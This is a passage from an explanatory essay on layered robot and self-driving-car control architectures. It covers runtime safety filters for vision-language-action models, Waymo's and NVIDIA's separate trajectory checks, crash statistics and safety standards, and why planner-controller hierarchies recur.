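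The division of labour resembles the one Kim and colleagues propose for the hot pan. The adjustment takes 0.356 milliseconds, about a fiftieth of the VLA's computing time. That figure excludes the VLM's computing time, so a filter of this kind reacts quickly only to an obstacle it has already been given.

Hu, Liu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks and ran 1,600 simulated trials with π0.5 as the controller. The filter raised the share of collision-free trials from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because π0.5 had been knocking over objects that then blocked its way. On the long tasks, though, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

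The robot still collided in nearly a third of the trials, despite a theorem that its hand can't hit the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the VLM names the right object and that the ellipsoids enclose the real obstacle and the real hand. Hu, Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to cases where these assumptions failed. The program discards the farthest 20% of the points as probable errors, but sometimes those points were part of the obstacle. The filter protects only the hand, so the elbow may still hit something.

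The verified part of AEGIS is therefore small and fast, as Simplex requires, but it depends on a VLM and a detection model that nobody has verified. Most filters that have to find obstacles in camera images will likewise depend on unverified models. A ring of distance sensors around the arm would be much simpler, but it couldn't distinguish the carton the arm should avoid from the cup it should pick up.

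### Pre-VLA

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo et al., 2026) replaced the equations with a trained network. The network receives the instruction, the image, the robot's joint positions and a chunk of five proposed actions, and estimates whether the chunk is good. If the score is too low, the VLA has to propose another.

The network was trained on about 1.2 million chunks from a simulator. A chunk counted as bad if it lowered the robot's expected reward by too much, with an extra penalty if a collision or a dropped object followed soon after. On new chunks, the network passed 2.0% of the bad ones and rejected 4.9% of the good ones.

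This check raised the average success rate of RynnVLA-002, a VLA, from 30.79% to 37.62% across four sets of LIBERO tasks. Choosing at random among several proposed chunks gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from how the network chose among them. Sun and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per set, too many for chance to explain the difference.

Pre-VLA is better at improving the robot's work than at guaranteeing safety, for three reasons. Its labels mix danger with poor performance, so a harmless but useless movement can count as bad. It is off for the first 20 steps, to avoid blocking the preparations for a task. And after five rejections, the robot carries out the rejected chunk with the best score, so if the VLA proposed only dangerous chunks, the robot would still carry one out. In Simplex, the fallback would take over at that point, but Pre-VLA has no fallback independent of the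 VLA.

It is also slow. Each check takes about 184 milliseconds, and together with the additional proposals, the checks raised the average time per step from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. By the stopping test, a robot moving at 1 m/s with no other protection would need about 1.35 metres to stop. That may be acceptable for an arm moving slowly over a table with nobody nearby, and a team could add a fast distance-based filter underneath.

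### A filtered robot that fails its task

Filters can also prevent a robot from doing its work. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested AEGIS on ten simulated tasks in which a robot had to pick up food among obstacles. They also tested their own method, FailBank, which uses a filter's corrections as training data. With π0.5 as the controller, they got these results:

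| | No filter | AEGIS | FailBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, ten tasks | 66.0% | 49.1% | 74.5% |
| Average cost of unwanted contact | 47.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Success, harder onion task | 81.3% | 1.3% | 82.7% |
| Cost of unwanted contact, harder onion task | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.004 |

In the harder onion task, the robot had to take an onion from among some bottles and put it in a bowl. The policy, π0.5, kept reaching for the onion, while the safety filter, AEGIS, kept pushing the hand away from the bottles and therefore from the onion. In one recorded attempt, AEGIS corrected the hand at every step from 40 to 88, and the robot later ran out of time. The filter had almost no collisions to prevent, since π0.5 hardly touched the bottles without it.

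This seems to contradict Hu, Liu and colleagues, who found that AEGIS raised the success rate. The most likely explanation is where the obstacles were placed. In their trials, a robot that hit an obstacle often failed its task as a result, so preventing collisions helped. When the target is right beside an obstacle, the filter interferes with the task. Teams should therefore test a filter on the robot's actual tasks, because the same filter can look helpful or harmful depending on the benchmark.

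An ordinary filter changes the command but not the policy, so the VLA outputs the same movement again a twentieth of a second later. FailBank tries to remove this disagreement between the VLA and the filter through further training. During data collection, the VLA controls the robot and the filter only records the corrections it would have made. The method keeps the corrections that look useful, adds successful actions that needed no correction, and trains the VLA on both. It accepts the new version only if checks show that it hasn't drifted too far from the old one. Cui and colleagues collected the data on a single task involving a mango, and success also improved on most of the other tasks.

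It was important that the filter only monitored attempts during data collection. When it was allowed to intervene, it saved five attempts that would have failed but caused eight failures in attempts that would have succeeded. The filter therefore caused eight of the nine failures in that data, so most of the mistakes the vision-language-action model (VLA) learned from would not have been its own.

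After training, FailBank's robot runs without a filter. It touches obstacles less often, but it loses the filter's main advantage, which is stopping the robot when it is about to touch one. On a harder task with a lemon, it had a contact cost of 110 and never succeeded. For a robot near people, it would make more sense to train the VLA this way and also keep the filter. The filter would have less to correct and would still protect the robot in cases the training missed.

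### When the camera is wrong

A filter that relies on the same camera as the VLA can fail along with it. If the video freezes, both keep using an outdated image. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for such failures by comparing the images with the robot's movements. If the joint readings show that the arm has moved 10 centimetres but the arm is in the same place in the image, the image is probably old.

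ActFovea then tries to repair the input. When Yu, Wang and colleagues covered part of the picture with a fixed pattern, the success rate of the VLA π0 fell to 49.3%, and the repair brought it back to 90.3%. Frozen video can't be repaired, so ActFovea suppresses the robot's movement instead, which it did in time in every trial. ActFovea complements a barrier function well because it checks one of the assumptions that the barrier function can't check. But it won't detect a glass door that the camera has never been able to pick up.

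### Limits that leave no way out

Moving obstacles can make a barrier function impossible to satisfy. In the earlier filter, the limit is 0.2 metres and γ is 2 per second. If a child 0.3 metres away walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the filter lets the distance shrink at no more than 0.2 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s or faster. If there is a wall behind the robot, no permitted command exists. The designer has to decide beforehand what the robot does then, such as standing still and lowering its arm. Hu, Liu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work, and FailBank's main results are for static ones.

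Less dramatic deadlocks may be more common. A robot that has to keep a hot pan a metre away from the child can't pass her in a narrow kitchen, and may wait until the pan is cold. The child is safe, but the table still isn't clear. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the similar point that most runtime filters for vehicles deal with immediate dangers such as collisions, not with whether the vehicle can still finish its mission with its remaining resources. Only a planner can find another way to do the task, so a filter that overrides often should report its overrides to the planner. Otherwise the planner will keep sending the robot into the same narrow gap.

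How readily a safety filter should override the policy depends on how much harm unnecessary and missed interventions would each do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where pilots tolerate hardly any false alarms, with lift doors, which should reopen whenever there is doubt because passengers lose only a few seconds. A household robot is probably closer to the lift, at least as long as waiting is harmless.

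A guarantee also covers only the limits someone has written down, so the robot still needs a semantic judge for hazards like the bleach. Li and colleagues list a unified runtime safety architecture for VLAs as an open problem, and combining a slow judge with a fast filter is a large part of that problem.

### When stopping is unsafe

Most of these examples assume that the robot can always stop, but many machines can't. A fixed-wing aircraft falls if it stops, so its fallback may be to circle safely, and a spacecraft's may be to stay in a safe orbit. In each case, the engineers need a state that the machine can stay in and a reliable way to get there.

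If a two-legged humanoid robot freezes every joint mid-step, it will usually fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In the usual simplified model of walking, the robot comes to rest only if it puts a foot down v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed, z is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. At 1 m/s, with the centre of mass one metre up, that distance is about 32 centimetres. To stop without falling, the robot therefore needs working balance control and a clear piece of floor for another step. If someone is standing there, it has to step somewhere else.

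Cutting the power, the traditional emergency stop for an industrial arm, is even worse because the legs give way. A humanoid could crouch or sit down instead, but that takes time and has to work from any posture, including when the robot is holding a pan.

Simplex's assurance argument relies on a fallback simple enough to verify, which makes it harder to apply to Figure's Helix 02, where the component that keeps the robot upright is a trained network with ten million parameters. Any fallback that requires the robot to take another step depends on that network. Figure could write a simpler balance controller for emergencies and prove the conditions under which it works, but the robot would then always have to walk slowly and carefully enough for that controller to keep it from falling.

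## Self-driving cars with a separate check on the learned driver

A self-driving car has an easier fallback than a walking robot, because it can usually brake to a stop without falling over. But the car moves faster, which leaves less time to decide when the fallback should take over. Waymo and NVIDIA put a separate check between a trained driving network and the car's controls. Tesla relies much more heavily on a single network.

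The importance of such a check depends on the level of automation. At Level 2 on the industry's scale, a person supervises the car and must correct its mistakes. At Level 4, the car drives itself under specified conditions, and nobody has to be ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4. NVIDIA's software operates at Level 2 in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and the company is preparing a Level 4 version.

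### How Waymo's car chooses a trajectory

Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes how its system works:

1. A fast network, the sensor fusion encoder, combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with a laser). It outputs a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers like Helix's vector.
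2. A slower VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images of rare or complicated scenes.
3. A decoder takes the outputs of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.
4. A separate validation layer on board verifies the trajectories.

Waymo gives a vehicle on fire as an example of a rare scene. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a car that planned its path using only the free space would drive past. The vision-language model (VLM) can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) called such signals "hints" and explained that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own.

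The VLM is therefore the most abstract part of the system, but it has little authority. It isn't quite a planner, because it doesn't send the decoder one subtask at a time. A diagram in Tsui (2026, *ML at Waymo*) shows the VLM sending the decoder both embeddings and text, so the channel between them combines the two kinds that household robots use.

The need for speed also limits the size of the other networks. Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains smaller "student" models that reproduce their behaviour and can run on board.

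### What the validation layer can check

A trajectory is a list of positions with times, and some tests need only that list. A car going round a bend of radius r at speed v has a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 15 m/s and a radius of 20 metres, that is about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide, so a program could reject this trajectory without any information about the road.

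A collision test also needs the positions and speeds of other road users as numbers. Suppose the trajectory takes the car through a certain point in two seconds, and a pedestrian three metres from that point is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. The car and the pedestrian will reach the point at the same time. A few lines of code can work this out from the pedestrian's position and speed, but not from pixels or an embedding. Similarly, a test for running a red light needs the position of the stop line and the colour of the light.

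This is why Waymo's network outputs objects and "roadgraph elements", such as lanes, as well as embeddings. The objects and roadgraph elements also reduce the computation needed for simulation and make automatic scoring easier, so Waymo would have reasons to keep them even without a validation layer.

The check's main weakness is that it may share the driving network's errors. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, she won't be on the list of objects, so the decoder may plan a path through her and a collision test based on the same list would pass it. The decoder also produces some of the signals used to validate trajectories, so the check may depend partly on the network it is checking. Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but neither account specifies whether it detects objects for itself. Lidar would help because its raw distance readings can show that something solid is ahead even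 if no network has recognized it.

According to the August account, the validation layer is "AI-based". It uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI to test every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This differs from Simplex, whose guarantee depends on a monitor simple enough to verify. A learned check could probably handle more situations, such as deciding when a car may cross a solid line to get around an obstruction, but engineers then have to show that the check is reliable.

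Waymo describes the layer as a "hard backstop" but doesn't explain what the car does after the layer rejects a proposal. Presumably the system has another proposal or a prepared stop ready.

The hard limits that Waymo describes are physical and legal, so the layer might not stop a car from driving past the burning vehicle, which could be both possible and lawful. Unless the layer's learned part recognizes the danger, the car's only protection is the VLM's hint, because semantic judgement in Waymo's system mostly takes the form of advice.

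### What decides between NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, contains two complete "stacks", or sets of programs that turn sensor data into a plan for the car. One is end-to-end, meaning a trained network takes images and outputs a trajectory. NVIDIA now runs a VLA called Alpamayo on this stack. The other, a classical stack, has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning.

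A diagram in NVIDIA's (2025) product brief for Halos, its vehicle safety system, shows most clearly how the end-to-end model and the classical stack fit together. The program that controls the car receives either a "validated" plan from the model or a fallback plan from the classical stack, so the classical stack can replace the model's plan as well as veto it. The diagram also includes boxes for "safety guardrails" and for "anomalies and uncertainty".

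NVIDIA's executives describe the test for switching between the two stacks differently. In The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), Xinzhou Wu says that the classical stack verifies that each trajectory is safe "at every frame" and that the software also compares the trajectories from the two stacks. According to TechInformed (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when the car is not very confident about a situation.

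These tests can disagree. If a van is double-parked, the network might plan to steer around it while the classical planner would wait behind it. A comparison would flag a conflict even though both plans are safe, but a safety test would let the network's plan through. If the network is confident in a plan that would hit a cyclist it hasn't detected, a confidence test could miss the error, but a safety test could catch it if the classical stack has detected the cyclist.

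The diagram suggests that NVIDIA combines a safety test with a measure of uncertainty. But neither the diagram nor the executives specify how close a collision must be, how large a disagreement must be, or how low confidence must fall to trigger the fallback. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often the classical stack takes over, or whether it does so early enough.

Checking every frame also requires an extremely low rate of false alarms. At ten frames a second, the car makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly rejected a good trajectory, and these errors were independent, the car would intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. On a fast road, needless braking could cause a rear-end collision.

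The check may also use older information than the network does. Wu says the end-to-end model takes less than 100 milliseconds, while classical stacks usually take several hundred. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 4.2 metres in 300. A classical stack with a 300-millisecond delay would test a new trajectory against an older view of the road. It can predict where known objects have moved since then, but a child who has just stepped out from behind a parked car might not be in that view yet. NVIDIA's actual delay may be shorter, because testing a plan takes less work than making one.

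### How independent the checks are

| | Waymo | NVIDIA DRIVE AV |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras and radar at Level 2, with lidar added for Level 4 |
| Detecting objects | The driving network supplies at least some of the check's information | The classical stack has its own perception module |
| Code of the check | Partly learned | Classical modules and rules |
| Power over a trajectory | Veto, with no published account of what replaces it | Veto and replacement by a fallback plan |
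| Person who can take over the driving | None in the car | The driver at Level 2, none at Level 4 |

NVIDIA's check seems more independent in its code. If the end-to-end network mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, the classical stack could still identify the person correctly. But classical stacks can also use trained networks. NVIDIA's safety report describes perception in older modular systems as relying on multiple deep neural networks. If engineers trained those networks on the same recordings as the end-to-end model, both stacks could fail on the same unusual object.

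Waymo's sensors give it an advantage over NVIDIA's current Level 2 system. If low sun blinds the cameras, Waymo's car still has lidar and radar, while both of NVIDIA's stacks lose the same images and have only radar left.

A fault in a shared processor could disable both stacks. Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) reports a test ride in a CLA that ran both on a single Orin processor. This is tolerable at Level 2 because the driver can take over. For Level 4, NVIDIA plans to add lidar and is considering two of its newer Thor processors. IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) describes a planned robotaxi with redundant computers, so that it can keep operating if one fails.

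### The case for relying on one network

Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued against relying on one network in an August 2026 Axios interview, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a car can't start over after a mistake. Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates.

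Waymo's experience makes this worth taking seriously, but the company gave no figures from those trials. Axios points out that Waymo would also benefit if regulators required the kind of system it has spent more than 15 years building.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, has argued against separating the parts of a driving system. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post by qwagrox, quotes two of his reasons. One is that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. For example, a driver may cross a lane marking to give a cyclist more room, and no short rule covers when that is right. The other is that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". A program that passes on a pedestrian's position and speed may leave out that she is looking at her phone, which a human driver would take into account.

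These are good objections to using hand-written modules to drive the car, but they are much weaker when the modules only check the driving, because a check doesn't need to capture everything that makes driving good. A check that doesn't account for the phone can still reject a trajectory that passes through the pedestrian.

Waymo's design also addresses part of the second objection. Its components exchange embeddings as well as lists of objects, and corrections pass through the whole model during training, as they do in an end-to-end system. The two companies therefore disagree less about how to train a driving network than the labels suggest. They differ more over whether a separate program can reject the network's output and whether the car needs lidar and detailed maps.

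Tesla could probably build such a program. According to a summary of a talk by Elluswamy that Merritt posted, the network can output objects, road boundaries and traffic lights on request. These outputs do not drive the car, but they help engineers find errors and ensure safety. The summary does not describe a program that uses them to block a trajectory while the car is driving. Hawkins (2026), in *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, describes Tesla as relying exclusively on end-to-end networks. Tesla may have an onboard check that it hasn't described, but the public evidence suggests that it does not have one.

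Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, makes a more commercial argument for end-to-end driving. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that building a separate network for every application would overload the company. With one general network, Wayve can spread the cost over many manufacturers.

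Wayve does not present the network as the whole safety case, though. Its February 2026 funding announcement, which the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published, refers to a "safety-by-design architecture". Chen says in *Q&A with NVIDIA* that Wayve and Waabi, which Axios also lists as an end-to-end company, are developing software for NVIDIA's redundant Hyperion hardware. An end-to-end driver can therefore run on a platform with other safeguards, as Alpamayo does.

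### What the crash figures measure

Tsui reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, they had about 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. They also had slightly more than 80% fewer crashes that caused any injury, and slightly more than 80% fewer that set off an airbag.

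These are large differences, and they are evidence that the system as a whole is safe. They do not show what the validation layer contributes. Suppose the network proposes d trajectories per million miles that would end in a crash, the layer catches a fraction c of them, and its own mistakes cause f crashes. The crash rate is then

d(1 − c) + f

The published figures contain only the total rate, so they don't show how much the layer contributes to safety. A rate of 0.2 could mean that the network makes 0.2 such mistakes and the layer catches none, in which case Waymo could remove the layer without affecting safety. It could also mean that the network makes 20 and the layer catches 99% of them, in which case removing it would raise the crash rate a hundredfold.

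Counting how often the layer rejects a trajectory would help, but it would overstate the layer's value because some rejected trajectories would have ended harmlessly. Another driver would have braked, or the network would have corrected itself a moment later. A better test would be to simulate the same scenes with the layer on and off. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles, so it could presumably do this without putting anyone at risk, but no such comparison seems to be public.

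Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't show whether the validation layer makes driving safer. Hawkins reports that Tesla's Full Self-Driving had covered more than 8.5 billion miles and that incidents involving it had included 23 injuries and at least two deaths. That is about one injury per 370 million miles, a rate so low that the injury count is almost certainly incomplete. Human drivers also supervised most of those miles and could prevent crashes. Even with complete records, the validation layer would be only one possible explanation for a difference in safety, because the two companies also use different sensors and maps and drive in different places.

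Tesla has since started driving without supervision. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a page about Elluswamy's June 2026 talk, reports his statement that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin run without a safety driver. The Information's *Tesla Eliminates Miami Safety Drivers, Nvidia Teams Up With Rival* (2026) reports the same change in Miami. These services should eventually allow a fairer comparison, though the differences in sensors and maps will remain.

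NVIDIA has tested its two-stack system against Tesla's system. An executive told Hawkins that drivers had to take over about equally often, with each system sometimes doing better than the other. The comparison doesn't show that the second stack makes ordinary driving better or worse. But takeovers are far more common than serious crashes, and the classical stack is there mainly for the rare cases.

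Crash counts also leave out some failures. During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo's cars blocked intersections. A stopped car may delay an ambulance without causing a crash.

### Why safety standards favour a separate component

Carmakers follow two main international standards for this kind of system. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even when everything works as designed, such as a perception system that sometimes misses a pedestrian.

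Under ISO 26262, engineers break a system into components, give each one safety requirements and verify that it meets them. This is difficult with an end-to-end network, because no separate part of it handles, for example, stopping at red lights. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, says in Maginative's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos* that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Wu says that engineers can verify each component of the classical stack under the standard.

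The network also changes too quickly for a slow approval process. Wu told The Verge that each day NVIDIA produces about ten versions of its end-to-end model and runs around five million simulated tests. As with Simplex, engineers don't have to verify the classical components again for each version.

At Level 4, the need for a fallback is more direct because something has to drive the car after the main system fails. NVIDIA explains that a Level 2 system can return control to the driver after a failure, but a Level 4 system has to keep operating safely until it reaches a condition of minimal risk, such as being parked at the roadside. A second copy of the same network on another computer would protect against a chip failure, but it would repeat the network's mistakes. A different program can also protect against some of those mistakes.

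Regulators want evidence about a system's limits as well as its average performance. In a 2026 post on robotaxi safety, NVIDIA writes that regulators require proof that a system isolates faults and never operates outside the boundaries its designers set. To address this, it offers a layer of rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, on an operating system that separates safety-critical programs from the rest. NVIDIA sells these components, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Its laboratory also issues inspection certificates that carmakers can submit when they apply for type approval, the official permission to sell a kind of vehicle.

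A separate component makes part of the safety argument much easier to write, though it does not satisfy the standards by itself. Under ISO 21448, the car still has to detect pedestrians reliably enough. The easier argument gives companies a reason to keep a classical stack even if it rarely prevents a crash, and this incentive is probably strongest where they need permission to operate. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that most of the European projects using NVIDIA's platform still needed regulatory approval in October 2026.

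## Testing the explanations for the recurrence

Waymo's and NVIDIA's cars have a separate check but no component that assigns subtasks. Most of the household robots and game agents have a component that assigns subtasks but no separate check. The table compares seven systems part by part. "None described" means the developer has not published a description of such a component, although one may exist.

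| System | Planner separate from controller | What ends a subtask | What can veto an action | Veto independent of the planner (in cars, of the driving network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3T | Yes | The sequencer, after a signal from the skills | Protective skills that always run | Yes |
| Helix 02 | Separate networks, but Figure trains S1 and S2 together | No explicit handover described | None described | – |
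| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Yes | The planner | The planner, and collision avoidance that it can trigger | Partly |
| HiSTEVE | Yes | A detector or a time limit | None over key presses | – |
| SIMA 2 | Only when Gemini Pro instructs it | The network itself, or a fixed number of steps with Gemini Pro | None described | – |
| Waymo | No subtasks; the VLM sends hints | – | The validation layer | Unclear, since it may use the network's list of objects |
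| DRIVE AV | No subtasks; a network proposes a trajectory | – | The classical stack | Largely |

Four of the seven systems have a planner that chooses subtasks and a separate controller that carries them out, if SIMA 2 counts when Gemini Pro instructs it. Helix 02 is a borderline case. Three systems, 3T and the two cars, have an override that can act against the planner or the driving network. Only 3T clearly has both, so the full arrangement of slow planner, fast controller and separate override is rare here. The planner-controller split and the override recur mostly in different systems, and they may have different causes.

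Systems differ in how they end a subtask. Accounts differ even for the original Helix, which Hu and colleagues list as using a fixed timer, while Figure described a progress estimate from S1. SIMA 2 is trained to stop acting when it completes a task. According to *SIMA 2*, the training examples include moments after a task when the player does nothing, and some tests fail an agent that keeps pressing keys after it has finished.

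The table can't show how common layering is, because it leaves out flat policies such as π0.5 and Tesla's driving network.

### Different speeds

If speed were the whole explanation, a separate planner would help only when the world changes while the planner is computing. The 1990s robots and Helix 02's balance network fit this prediction well. Speed also explains why SIMA 2 uses a small Gemini model, since a larger one would have reacted too slowly.

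But Hu and colleagues treated latency as unimportant, and their planner still helped. In the control loop they describe, the simulated world advances only when the controller acts, so a slow planner doesn't hurt performance.

Hu and colleagues also varied how long the controller ran before the planner took over again. Shorter intervals generally gave better results, but the researchers recommend four to eight seconds, mainly to save computation. Speed explains why the planner runs less often than the controller and why the controller has to be small, but not why a robot needs a planner when nothing on the table in front of it is moving.

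### Unequal data

Developers have far more text and images about how to do things than recordings of robots doing them. If that is why they separate planning from control, the planner should help most with unfamiliar sequences, and it should help less when the controller has learned more about the task. π0.7's trouble with the air fryer fits the first prediction.

HiSTEVE offers a small test of the second explanation. Tang, Guan and colleagues taught one version of the controller facts about Minecraft before it learned to play. Without the full harness, this training raised the success rate on long tasks from 7.1% to 14.3%. Knowledge inside the controller seems to have partly substituted for the planner, although the difference amounts to one task in fourteen.

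How a team collects recordings can also produce the split. For some of SIMA 2's data, one person watched the game and gave instructions while another played. The team then cut most of the recordings into short segments with one instruction each. A network trained on these segments mainly learns to follow short instructions, so it is not surprising that it benefits when another model provides them.

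Unequal data cannot explain the split in 3T, because people wrote its planner and skills by hand. The split has therefore had different causes at different times. Gat's robots needed it mainly because planning was slow, while current robots also need it because they have few recordings of long tasks.

Another reason to divide a network is that two jobs can interfere with each other during training. In Minecraft, moving the mouse turns the player's head in the open world but moves a cursor in a menu. Tang, Guan and colleagues found that these two uses pulled shared parameters in conflicting directions, so they gave each use its own small set of scaling parameters and its own codes for mouse movement. Success rose from 41.1% to 80.7% on single tasks and from 3.6% to 14.3% on long tasks. Neither part directs the other, however, so interference is a good reason to split a network but a much weaker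 reason to arrange the parts in layers.

### Cheaper assurance

A separate override lets engineers verify a small program instead of a large network. If this is why teams build one, overrides should appear where mistakes can injure people and someone has to approve the machine, and should be missing elsewhere. The table fits this prediction fairly well, since both cars have an override and neither game agent does.

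But safety cannot explain the split between planning and control. HiSTEVE has a separate planner even though it cannot hurt anyone, and SIMA 2's developers added one too. The cars, by contrast, have safety overrides but no planner that issues subtasks.

Two cases fit the assurance explanation badly. Tesla's cars face the same dangers as Waymo's, but Tesla has described no onboard check that can reject the network's output, so danger alone does not force a company to build one. Helix 02 is a heavy machine designed for homes, and Figure has described no override for it either. Figure may have an ordinary emergency stop that it didn't think worth mentioning. It may also be under less pressure to prove safety than a robotaxi company that needs a permit. If the assurance explanation is right, independent overrides should become common in household robots as regulators and insurers take an interest,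 but not in game agents.

### Who learned from whom

The teams could also simply have copied one another. The links between them are easy to find.

Gemini Robotics 1.5, SIMA 2 and Waymo's VLM all derive from Gemini, and their developers all belong to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The seven systems therefore give at most five independent cases. HiSTEVE's controller and detector also share an ancestor, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

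Author lists show that researchers took the idea with them from one project to another. Michael Ahn wrote a 2019 paper on hierarchical control of walking robots with Ofir Nachum and others, and was later first author of the SayCan paper. Noah Brown, Chelsea Finn and Karol Hausman worked on SayCan at Google and then on π0 at Physical Intelligence. Sergey Levine, who also worked on π0, had worked with Nachum on why hierarchy helps in reinforcement learning. These shared authors link hierarchical reinforcement learning fairly directly to two of the leading robotics groups.

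Humanoid.guide, a commercial site about humanoid robots, notes that Aaron Saunders, formerly chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics, is now at Google DeepMind. His job change links the two companies, but it doesn't show that a design moved with him.

Hu and colleagues trace hierarchy to earlier work, including Brooks's subsumption robots, the options framework and SayCan. *SIMA 2* compares its training with that of Gemini Robotics. These references make it very hard to argue that the teams discovered layering separately.

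Copying from earlier systems explains how a team learned of a design, but not why the team kept it. If imitation were the only reason for including a planner, removing it should not hurt performance. Hu and colleagues removed it and success fell sharply, both with Google's models and with a combination of Alibaba's and Physical Intelligence's. So imitation alone is not a good explanation for the planner. Imitation is harder to rule out for the overrides in cars, because no comparable test seems to be public.

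The systems end subtasks in different ways, and a team that copied everything would probably have copied this too. This is only weak evidence against wholesale copying, because the options framework lets designers end a subtask however they like.

### System 1 and System 2

Figure and NVIDIA both named their slow network System 2 and their fast one System 1. Daniel Kahneman popularised these names in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), but he took them from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. Hu and colleagues also cite the book when they call the division of labour in robots "biologically inspired".

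The names are evidence that the teams read the same book or each other's announcements, but poor evidence that the machines work alike. In Kahneman's account, System 2 monitors System 1's suggestions and can overrule them. Helix's slow network, S2, doesn't seem to have that power in anything Figure has published. It supplies a goal, and S1 decides how to move.

The two companies' versions also differ, since only Helix's fast network receives its own camera images. Helix 02 then added a System 0 for balance, which has no counterpart in Kahneman's book.

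A design can also have the structure without using the names. 3T had a slow planner and fast skills long before the book came out. To count independent cases, it is better to ignore the labels and look at what each component receives, sends and can stop.

### Simon's watchmakers

Layers might also recur because of the nature of tasks in general, regardless of who builds the machine. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, made the classic argument for this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962).

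Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever he is interrupted. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins the groups. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part, Tempus finishes a watch in about one of every 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000), while Hora finishes a group in about 90% of his attempts (0.99^10). A completion check gives a robot the same kind of advantage, whatever the speed of its components.

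Simon also described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the links within each part are much stronger than the links between parts. His example was a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so someone predicting the temperature over the next few hours can use one average for each room and ignore the cubicles.

Clearing a table is nearly decomposable most of the time. The planner needs the cup's location, but not how hard the fingers pressed while moving it. However, if the robot sets a pan on the stove with its handle against the wall, the next step may be impossible, and the description "the pan is on the stove" omits the handle's position. Layers should work well only when such details seldom affect later steps.

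### Why unlike layers can beat equal ones

The best evidence of independent origin comes from animals, whose nervous systems were not copied from robot designs. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019) discusses two loops that steer the human eye. A reflex turns the eyes against the movement of the head within about 10 milliseconds. Visual tracking follows moving objects more accurately but takes about 100 milliseconds. As a result, a hand waved in front of your face blurs above one or two waves a second, but if you hold the hand still and shake your head, it stays sharp at much higher speeds.

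The nerve that serves the reflex has about 20,000 thick fibres, which carry signals quickly. The optic nerve has about a million thin ones, which are slower but carry more information in total. A nerve of fixed thickness has to trade speed against the total information it carries.

Nakahira and colleagues turned this trade-off into a theorem about a cyclist trying to stay in the middle of a trail:

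x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) + u(t)

Here x is the distance from the middle at step t, w is the push from bumps and bends, and u is the correction. Suppose that w is never larger than 1, the correction comes T steps late, and the control loop can carry R bits of information per step. Then in the worst case the error is at least

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

The first term is the error from delay, because the cyclist drifts for T steps before the correction arrives. The second is the error from imprecision, which roughly halves with each extra bit once R is more than a few bits.

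Now give the cyclist two loops. A reflex handles bumps of size up to ε, and a planning loop handles bends of size up to 1. The worst error is then at least

ε × [T_r + T_i + 1/(2^(R_r) − 1)] + 1/(2^(R_p) − 1)

where T_r is the signalling delay of the reflex, T_i covers its other delays, and R_r and R_p are the information rates of the reflex and the planning loop. The planning loop has no delay term because the cyclist sees each bend in advance.

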